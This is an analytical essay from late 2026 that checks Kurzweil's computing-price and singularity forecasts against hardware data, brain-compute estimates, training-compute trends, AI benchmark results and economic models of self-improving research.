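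But a plain exponential would also have been wrong. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had accepted the formula's figure for that year and extended the twentieth century's average pace, a doubling every 25 months. The forecast for 2025 would have been 10^13 cps for $1,000, about 17 times too low on the eight-bit count. Extending the pace of the year 2000 would have given a figure 25 times too high. Computing per dollar actually doubled about every 19 months. This supports Kurzweil in that it was faster than the twentieth-century average, but counts against him in that it was slower than the pace at the century's end.

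### Waiting for the next technology

Kurzweil's defenders have a serious reply, set out in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. They argue that ten or fifteen years of GPU data can't refute a curve that runs through the whole series of technologies, because the data cover only one technology, probably in the flattening part of its S-curve.

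History offers some support for this. According to Nordhaus's figures, computing improved slowly for two decades after 1960, then sped up enough to make up much of the lost ground, so the slowdown visible in 1979 was not the end of the curve.

The post's evidence is weaker. Its author added one recent product to Kurzweil's chart, an AMD graphics card that cost $270, and wrote that the trend had "persisted essentially unabated" to 2023. Jurvetson's *transcending moores law* (2009), with a chart he later extended to 2016, also reports a double exponential that has held for over a century. But the AMD card delivers about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, 135 times less than the 2005 formula gives for 2023. The curve climbs 21 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 2023, so an error of 135 times is only about a tenth of the chart's height, and the trend can easily look intact. When a reader asked about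 the fit, the post's author said it was matched by eye to Kurzweil's curve, so it doesn't independently confirm that curve.

The post makes a testable forecast. Its author wrote that a plain exponential would make computing about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2030, while the bending curve would make it something like a thousand times cheaper. Epoch AI's series covers the first two and three-quarter years of that period. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, which matches the pace of a tenfold gain in seven years. A steady thousandfold pace would have given a factor of 15, and Kurzweil's formula, which starts more slowly and then steepens, gives about eight.

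A commenter who had worked as a chip designer used data from a longer period to argue that the doubling time wasn't shrinking. On Wikipedia's list of the cheapest machines, the first hundredfold improvement after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from 11 months to 16 and then to 20. The list isn't a strong source, since AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm its figure for 2015 and failed. Still, its errors would have to be large to make a shrinking doubling time look like a lengthening one.

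The reply also has a problem: if a slow spell always means that the old technology is flattening, no slow spell can count against the curve. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say how long the wait for the next technology may last. The longer the wait, the more that technology must improve to return to the curve. Computing per dollar would have to double every six months for ten years, starting from the eight-bit figure for 2025, to match Kurzweil's formula by 2035. None of the series above shows a decade of growth close to that rate.

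The successor may already have arrived. AI developers moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, and partly on to chips such as Google's that do little except the arithmetic of neural networks. Epoch AI's figures cover GPUs and these specialized chips, but not ordinary processors. Nvidia's best-selling chip of late 2025 was 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 chip of 2016, whereas Kurzweil's formula rises by a factor of about 770 over those nine years. These chips are all still silicon circuits, though, and Kurzweil's sixth paradigm was supposed to be something else, such as three-dimensional circuits. If they don't count, the sixth paradigm is late, since he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest.

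### Heat

For decades, chipmakers benefited from a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Making a transistor's length and width 0.7 times as large halved its area and let it switch about 40% faster. Chipmakers could also lower the voltage in proportion, which halved the power each transistor used. A chip could then hold twice as many transistors and run faster without getting hotter. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Dennard scaling ended between 2005 and 2010 because of leakage currents, the electricity that seeps through a transistor even when it is switched off. After that, a chip with twice as many transistors needed more power or had to leave some of them idle.

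Transistor density had kept up well until then. *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy from the spacing of its gates and wires, and finds that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later declared the law over in *The End of Moore's Law*. He wrote that it had a "solid fifty year run" and thought its end would open up many new opportunities.

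Vinge said in 1993 that if the brain was far more powerful than most people believed, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate enough of their own work. Price-performance did not level off. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series rises tenfold every four years from 2000 to 2014. The automatic gain in speed from making transistors smaller did end, but this happened a few years later than Vinge's date and was caused by heat, not the difficulty of design. The continued rise in price-performance is modest evidence against Vinge's scenario, though it can't show which part of his reasoning failed. He may have been wrong that a very powerful brain would mean an early end to progress in hardware, or the brain may not be that powerful.

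Heat also sets the hardest of the more distant limits. By *Landauer's principle*, a computer that erases one bit must use at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. One commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argued that a practical machine would probably need more than 100kT per erased bit, or about 4 × 10^−19 joules, because otherwise random thermal motion would corrupt its results.

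The energy needed to erase bits hardly matters for Kurzweil's first milestone. A machine that does 10^16 calculations a second and erases one bit in each would need only four thousandths of a watt, even at 100kT per bit. At the 10^26 calculations a second of the 2049 milestone, it would need 41 million watts. Even at Landauer's absolute minimum, it would need about 290,000 watts, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a day and a half of electricity would cost more than the $1,000 machine. Long before that point, hardware would no longer be the main cost of computing, so a curve of calculations per $1,000 of hardware would no longer measure the price of computing.

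Engineers could in principle get under this limit with *reversible* computing, in which a machine avoids erasing information. The commenter expected this to slow progress, because reversible machines need more operations and more space to do the same job. The commenter also doubted the value of three-dimensional chips. Stacking layers adds transistors but doesn't make them more efficient, so most would have to stay switched off at any moment. This is a problem for Kurzweil, whose favourite candidate for the next paradigm was the three-dimensional chip. The objection doesn't apply if the new technology uses far less energy per operation, as the brain does.

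Other physical limits are much less pressing. For instance, the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system with a given energy can change state, but the limit for one joule is 6 × 10^33 changes a second.

### Factories, shortages and electricity

Prices can also stop falling for economic reasons. Moore's original argument left out the cost of building a factory. Tuomi notes that this cost then grew roughly exponentially, to $2 billion by April 2002. (The research effort behind each improvement has grown too, as a later section discusses.) With factories this expensive, chips get cheaper only if they sell in enormous numbers, so the industry needs demand to keep growing. Tuomi thought that new products had repeatedly created this demand just in time: calculators and digital clocks, then minicomputers, the personal computer, and the World Wide Web. AI now seems to be doing the same.

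*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* expresses the hope that demand for AI would lower prices even if chips stopped improving, because manufacturers would learn to make the same hardware more cheaply. That may be right in the long run, but in the short run demand put upward pressure on prices. Buyers in Epoch AI's data spent under $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The total performance they bought per quarter rose about 40-fold, with higher spending accounting for a factor of 16 and better performance per dollar for only 2.5. Meanwhile, Nvidia could keep its prices far above its costs. In Kurzweil's equations, growing expenditure only speeds up progress, but when supply is limited it also makes computing more expensive.

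Chip prices reflect only part of the effect of the 2026 shortages of memory and electric power. More expensive memory raises the price of an AI chip, because the chip is sold with memory included. Epoch AI's measure excludes the rest of the server, the building and the electricity, and its data so far end with 2025. A shortage could therefore slow the growth of usable computing while measured performance per dollar kept rising.

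Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, calculated that by about 2062 the internet would need all the world's electricity, equal to the output of 1,500 nuclear power stations, and concluded that the singularity was out of reach with current technology. But his calculation has the amount of stored information doubling every year, while its share of the world's electricity starts at 2% and rises by only two percentage points a year. If each byte had kept needing the same amount of power, that share would have reached 100% in less than six years. It didn't, because storage and computing became more efficient. Such forecasts depend above all on how much energy each operation takes, which his model leaves out.

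### Where an S-curve would level off

The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In Lahoz-Beltra's summary, Modis argues that all natural growth follows S-curves, and that world population and the total amount of oil produced in the United States both looked exponential before their growth slowed. He expects computers to level off too, at about 10^25 operations per second some time after 2045, whereas Kurzweil's trend would carry them to 10^50 and beyond.

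The general point is hard to dispute, and Kurzweil accepts it for each technology and ultimately for computing as a whole. Modis's ceiling of 10^25 is easier to dispute, because data from the early part of an S-curve can't be used to determine where the curve will level off. His ceiling is only about 17 times the 6 × 10^23 that Lahoz-Beltra gives for 2045 on the exponential trend. If computing were on such a curve, growth would seem normal until a few years before it stopped.

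Modis has also fitted an S-curve to the growth of complexity in the universe as a whole. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, he found that it fit the data better than an exponential and that the rate of growth should have peaked around 1990. This finding doesn't help in judging the growth of computing, because the 1990s were among the fastest decades on record for computing per dollar, and because complexity, like Kurzweil's "progress", has no agreed unit.

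### How far ahead can anyone extrapolate?

Forecasts based on a trend become less reliable the further ahead they look, even when no obstacle is visible, and this loss of reliability can be estimated. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year brings the usual improvement plus or minus a random shock with a permanent effect. They then made forecasts from past dates, using only what was known at the time, and compared the errors with those the model implies.

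In the simplest version of the model, the typical error of a forecast is

σ √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly surprise, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of years of data behind the forecast. The τ under the root comes from surprises that pile up between now and then. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true average pace, and it takes over once the forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past.

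Suppose that a typical yearly surprise makes computing 1.5 times cheaper or more expensive than expected, and that a forecaster has 20 years of data. The typical forecast error is then a factor of 2.8 five years ahead, 13 at 20 years and 85 at 40 years. Larger errors would be common.

The model assumes a constant average pace. For his curve, Kurzweil also has to estimate how fast the pace is changing, and the effect of a mistake in that estimate grows with the square of the time projected ahead. His formula fitted the twentieth century well, but a small error in its curvature would have been hard to see over that period, and 25 years later it could account for much of the factor of 290.

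Kurzweil predicts that in 2049, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, equal to all human brains combined. Computing per dollar would have to double 39 times from the eight-bit figure for the end of 2025 to reach that level. At Epoch's central estimate of 1.7 years per doubling, this would happen in 2092, and its range of 1.4 to 2.3 years gives dates from 2080 to 2115. Electricity costs could make the price of hardware irrelevant before then.

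## Does enough cheap computing produce intelligence?

A forecaster has to know how much computing a human brain does to predict from the price of computing when machines will be intelligent. Nobody can measure this directly. The main estimates range from 10^12 to 10^19 calculations per second, and some arguments imply higher figures.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He assumed the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina took 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated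 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

That leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 for the brain's computing power was his third. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10^13. He later kept the same estimate for the retina but scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that the computers of the 1970s, at a million instructions per second, were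 already fast enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

Kurzweil's working figure of 10^16 cps is for a machine that does what each region of the brain does without copying its neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he estimated that a neuron-by-neuron simulation would take 10^19 cps, by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second through each connection, and 1,000 calculations per signal.

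Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reviewed four estimation methods for the research funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most resembles Kurzweil's multiplication, since it adds up the operations needed to model the signals between cells. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so he estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's connections every second, while Kurzweil estimated 10^16. He also allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, where Kurzweil allowed 1,000. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, the top of which is one hundredth of Kurzweil's neuron-level figure.

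Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from one part of the brain. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain, because the multiplier ranges from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether it is based on neurons, connections, volume or energy use. Together these choices give estimates for the whole brain from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second. Carlsmith tried the same approach with image-recognition networks and the visual cortex and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he calls some of his inputs "very made-up".

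The other two methods are less direct. The first uses Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase bits, which would allow a conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts at most about 10^21 eight-bit operations per second. This is not a strict ceiling for a brain, which may not compute with operations of that kind, though several of the experts were confident that the real requirement is far lower. The second method compares signal traffic inside the brain with that inside computers. One rough attempt gave 10^14 or less and another gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith had not checked either.

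Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not enough to do everything a brain does, and put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. He estimated how much would be enough because even a perfect count of the brain's operations wouldn't tell engineers the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge has ever crossed the river. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are sufficient, but a better design might need far fewer.

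### What the disagreement does to the dates

Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate adds 3.3 doublings, or 5.6 years at the recent pace of 1.7 years per doubling. The table starts from the speed of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, measured in eight-bit calculations. It treats Moravec's instructions, Kurzweil's calculations and Carlsmith's operations as the same unit, which is crude.

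| Estimate | Calculations per second | Cost in chips, end of 2025 | Year when $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled from the retina | 10^14 | $570 | already reached |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $5,700 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10^16 | $57,000 | 2035 |
| Carlsmith, top of his preferred range | 10^17 | $570,000 | 2041 |
| Kurzweil, every neuron | 10^19 | $57 million | 2052 |
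| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | $5.7 billion | 2064 |

Kurzweil's two figures are 17 years apart, or 14 to 23 years across Epoch AI's range for the doubling time. His 2005 formula puts them only nine years apart, so his remark that large errors in the brain estimate hardly matter is much less true of actual hardware.

But the third column makes the fourth seem largely irrelevant, because a company that wants a machine with the power of one brain doesn't have to wait until it costs $1,000. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit calculations per second, so the whole site could in theory do 3 × 10^21, three times the level that Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough.

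Running a mind takes memory and links between chips as well as operations per second. A data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI still lacks the raw hardware to *run* a human-level mind.

### Running a mind and making one

Moravec's own figures show why having the hardware isn't enough. In 2004 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did more than 10^13 operations per second, for about $6 million. By his 1980s estimate, that was enough to match a human brain, but no human-level machine appeared. Moravec pointed out that supercomputers of this kind weren't available for robotics. He had earlier asked why anybody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available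 inexpensively. His explanation is reasonable, but it implies that somebody still has to use a great deal of computing to find the right program.

Machine learning has made it possible to measure the computing required. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, usually counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Training requires running the system an enormous number of times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many.

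Moravec predicted this in 1998. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of anything that fits into a robot, to do the learning once and copy the results into many cheap machines. A developer can therefore spend far more on making a mind than any customer would pay to run one, so Kurzweil's measure, the computing power that $1,000 buys, is a poor guide to when somebody can afford to make one.

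One can compare training a model with the computing a brain does while it grows up. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain would do about 10^24 operations in thirty years. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times as much. With Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 operations per second, the training run is still about 50 times as large. With his neuron-level figure, the brain does 19 times as much computing as the training run.

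So on the low and middle estimates, developers have already used far more computing to train a single model than a brain uses while growing up, yet the results of 2026 show that such models still lack some abilities that people have. The comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because it doesn't count the very long period of evolution that produced the structure a brain starts with. It also leaves out the developers' failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from media reports that most of the computing OpenAI used in 2024 went on experiments, not on final training runs or serving customers.

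### Where the growth in training compute came from

If cheap computing produces intelligence, it should do so through training. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold), but the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add up, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. By this measure, cheaper chips account for 25% of the growth. The factors were measured over different periods, however, and the share drops to 18% if one uses the longer GPU series from 2006 to 2021, in which performance per dollar rose about 1.33-fold a year.

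Training compute for the top models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. If computing per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, cheaper chips would account for a factor of about ten over that period, and other causes for the remaining factor of a thousand. A factor of ten is a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which can make the contribution of chips sound larger than it is.

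Higher spending explains most of the remaining growth. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from falling prices, that gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Another Epoch AI series shows spending growing only 2.4-fold a year, with about half the money going to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy. At that lower rate, spending would explain a little over half of the growth instead of nearly four-fifths, but still much more than falling prices do.

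The money bought more chips and kept them busy for longer. Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into three physical factors:

| Source of growth since 2018 | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips per training run | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

The first row shows speed, not price. Nvidia's GB300, for example, is roughly 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016, but it costs 5.5 times as much. Developers may also have got better at keeping their chips busy, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but this estimate is based on just 22 models.

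This kind of accounting doesn't identify causes. Cheaper chips may well have persuaded companies to spend more, as Kurzweil's second feedback loop describes. Today's spending would also have achieved little at old prices. According to his formula's figure for 2000, a dollar then bought about 1/70,000 as much computing as it did at the end of 2025, so a $100 million training run would have cost about $7 trillion. Decades of falling prices made the recent growth possible, but did not drive the rapid rise in training compute after 2020.

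The other sources will be harder to keep going. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, a $200 million training run becomes a $100 billion run in five years. Epoch AI expects that runs longer than about nine months will make little economic sense, presumably because developers who start later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, leading models will reach that length around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. Training compute is growing twice as fast, and no single run can outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI still thinks the main trends will probably last until 2030. If spending and run lengths then stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as the price of computing fell, and the growth that now takes one year would take four.

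### Getting more from the same computing

Developers have also learned to reach a given level of ability with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data improve this *algorithmic efficiency* about threefold a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained its v3 model with a tenth of the computing that the next best open model needed. One of its techniques, the "mixture of experts", activates only part of the network for each piece of text.

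Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how much computing different models needed to reach the same score, and the answer depends on which scores they choose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale using only their benchmark results, with no information about dates or computing. It then uses the scale to estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement and gets results consistent with earlier work, which is somewhat reassuring.

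If training compute grows fivefold a year and each unit becomes three times as useful, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for only 15% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

The price of using AI has moved in the same way. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of text from language models fell more than tenfold at equal performance, though unevenly across tasks. Over roughly the same period, chip performance per dollar improved by less than a factor of two. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a more recent case. In November, OpenAI's smaller model GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September, at about 15% of the cost per task. Companies set their own prices, so competition may explain some of the drop, but hardware improves too slowly to explain a drop this large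 in eleven weeks.

### What machines could do by late 2026

The broadest measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The zero point and units are arbitrary, set by fixing GPT-5 at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of software task that a model could complete. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks.

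Scores on individual benchmarks have risen faster. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its *GPT-6 Astra* had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. The best model had scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March. But Astra's 99.9% depended on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI used an adapter with memory-management features that it had designed. The software vendor MindStudio notes that OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. On the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a remarkable rise from 0.5% in six months.

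METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models' *time horizons*. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, the model's time horizon, had been doubling about every four months. By May 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR called any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

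The time horizon is also an uneven unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI progress could speed up or slow down even while the doubling time stays constant.

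In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

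Epoch AI reached a similar result that month when it gave six models real tasks from its own office work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research, and that the gap is growing. He doesn't have comparable data from Anthropic. Naam is criticising how much the benchmarks exaggerate, and he too calls the real capabilities impressive.

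### How much cheaper chips contributed

AI therefore improved very quickly in years when computing missed Kurzweil's price curve by a factor of more than a hundred on most ways of counting. Sceptics who expected slower hardware to mean slow AI were wrong, but Kurzweil's curve can't have produced the progress, because computing never followed it.

A rough calculation shows how much the actual fall in prices might have contributed. It assumes that the whole rise of 14 ECI points a year came from training compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Fivefold growth is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase adds 20 points. On these assumptions, cheaper chips supplied about 3.5 of the 14 points a year, or about 2 if part of the rise is attributed to gains in algorithmic efficiency.

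The assumption probably overstates the role of computing. Training compute grew at much the same rate before and after September 2024, but progress on the index became more than twice as fast when developers adopted reasoning models. This acceleration came from a change in method, although reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer. METR found a similar pattern at Anthropic, whose models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, which the next section discusses.

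Computing still matters. Larger training runs produced new kinds of ability, not just the old ones at higher speed, so Vinge's analogy of a fast-thinking dog is misleading here. But ability grows roughly with the logarithm of computing. Exponential growth in computing has produced steady, linear gains on the ECI, much as Thorstad observed for chess and weather prediction. How impressive those gains are again depends on the scale, since 14 points a year also corresponded to a task horizon that doubled about every four months.

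### Scoring the dates

| Prediction | Due | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | by 2000 | wrong |
| Moravec (mid-1980s): 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | right, by 2020 |
| Moravec (1990s): 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 | about 2030 | right, about five years early |
| Kurzweil (2005): 10^16 cps for $1,000 | 2023 | wrong, by a factor of 57 at the end of 2025 |
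| Vinge (1993): greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | undecided |
| Kurzweil (1999): human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | undecided |

Moravec's hardware forecasts held up surprisingly well. In 2020 a single Nvidia V100 chip cost about $10,000 and did up to 10^14 operations per second, ten times his figure. However, assessments of his forecasts count only the chip, at its theoretical peak, while he had whole computers in mind. He also used a simpler method than Kurzweil, projecting the historical fall in costs and updating the projection when new data arrived. But he was really trying to predict human-level robots, and on that he is in the same position as Vinge and Kurzweil.

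Good, who had no trend to extrapolate, was simply wrong.

Vinge's forecast has four years left to come true, but it requires machines that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. A machine that solves nearly all of FrontierMath but can't design a useful test for other machines doesn't qualify. The forecast seems much more plausible than it did in 2010, but models would have to improve a great deal at the kind of work where METR found them weak.

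Kurzweil makes a weaker prediction, that a machine will pass a strict Turing test by 2029. A model might well pass while still falling short of an Epoch AI employee, because judges can't easily tell from a conversation whether it would show sound judgement over months. If so, he could win his bet with Kapor while people still disputed whether human-level intelligence had arrived. A win would also be weak evidence for his price curve, since developers would have achieved it by spending more and finding better methods.

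Other forecasters give dates both earlier and later than these. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a singularity comes fairly soon. Naam says influential forecasts of this kind imply that in 2027 AI systems will do tasks on their own that take people years. He replies that OpenAI's internal task horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts imply. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance work on deep learning and AI safety, though this is a company's target and covers only one profession.

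Forecasts with later dates use broader definitions, such as human-level machine intelligence (around 2060 in the survey that Kurzweil cites) or superhuman AI (2046 to 2056 in Walsh's guess). Both forecasts predate the language models of the 2020s. Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. A system could automate much of AI research in 2028, pass Kurzweil's test in 2029, and still not surpass people in every way by the end of 2030. OpenAI and Kurzweil would then both be right, but Vinge's expectation would not have been met.

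## Does progress feed on itself strongly enough to run away?

Progress that follows dW/dt = W^a runs away only if the exponent *a* is above 1. Better technology doesn't automatically bring more researchers while people do the research, but if machines do it, an improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce, which raises *a*. Whether this lifts *a* above 1 depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

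### How returns to research set the exponent

Economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let W be the level of a technology and L the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, the model reads

dW/dt = L^λ × W^(1−β)

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if λ is ½, they make only 41% more. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as W rises. If β is 0, a staff of fixed size improves W by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage shrinks as W rises.

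For a fixed human staff, *a* is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows how automation changes this. Suppose that W is the efficiency of AI software and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to W. Putting this into the model gives

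dW/dt = W^(1+λ−β)

Now *a* is above 1, and growth runs away, whenever the ratio λ/β, the usual measure of returns to research, exceeds 1. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer. Machines that also became cleverer could do better, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

Kurzweil's equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* fall exactly on the border between growth that runs away and growth that doesn't. He assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and spending, which in Jones's terms makes λ and β both 1. Each doubling of knowledge takes twice as much research as the one before, but computing power doubles along with knowledge and supplies the extra research. Growth is therefore exponential as long as spending stays constant.

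### What the chip industry's falling productivity implies

The best-known measurement of β comes from chips. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, found the eighteen-fold rise in research effort per doubling that Thorstad cites against Bostrom. By 2014, a research staff of the 1971 size would have needed 36 years to achieve a doubling that took the industry two.

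At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and each took only about 14% more effort than the last. In Kurzweil's equations, each doubling takes 100% more effort than the last, which is far more pessimistic than Bloom's data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates returns to research by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort behind it. For chips, that is about 35% a year divided by 7%, or roughly 5.

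If the researchers were programs running on the chips they designed, each doubling would double their number, while the next doubling would need only 14% more work. If the first took two years, the second would take about 14 months, and all the doublings would fit into 4.7 years, compared with four in the original speed explosion. The exponent *a* would be about 1.8, as it was in Bostrom's model with the same data. Bloom's finding that progress in chips slows unless research effort keeps growing doesn't rule out copied researchers supplying that growth.

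The calculation assumes that research effort consists only of researchers and that adding more of them doesn't make each one less productive. Bloom's figures also cover laboratories and equipment, which nobody can copy like software. If researchers and these other inputs can partly replace one another, then with returns of 5, *a* would stay above 1 as long as the copied researchers supplied more than about a fifth of the effective effort. But if every new chip needs a new factory that takes years to build, construction time limits the pace of progress.

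### Forecasts and tests from economic history

In a 2008 article on the economics of the singularity, summarised by Hutter, Robin Hanson reached the idea of a runaway economy from past economic growth rather than a hardware trend. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argued that if superhuman machines caused a similar change, output might double every month or possibly every week.

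Those two transitions made growth about 280 and 60 times faster. Speedups of the same size would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to roughly three weeks or three months. A weekly doubling would require a speedup of about 780 times, larger than either precedent. Two cases are weak evidence for a pattern, and they don't indicate when the next jump would come. They do show that growth of a few percent a year is not a permanent feature of economies.

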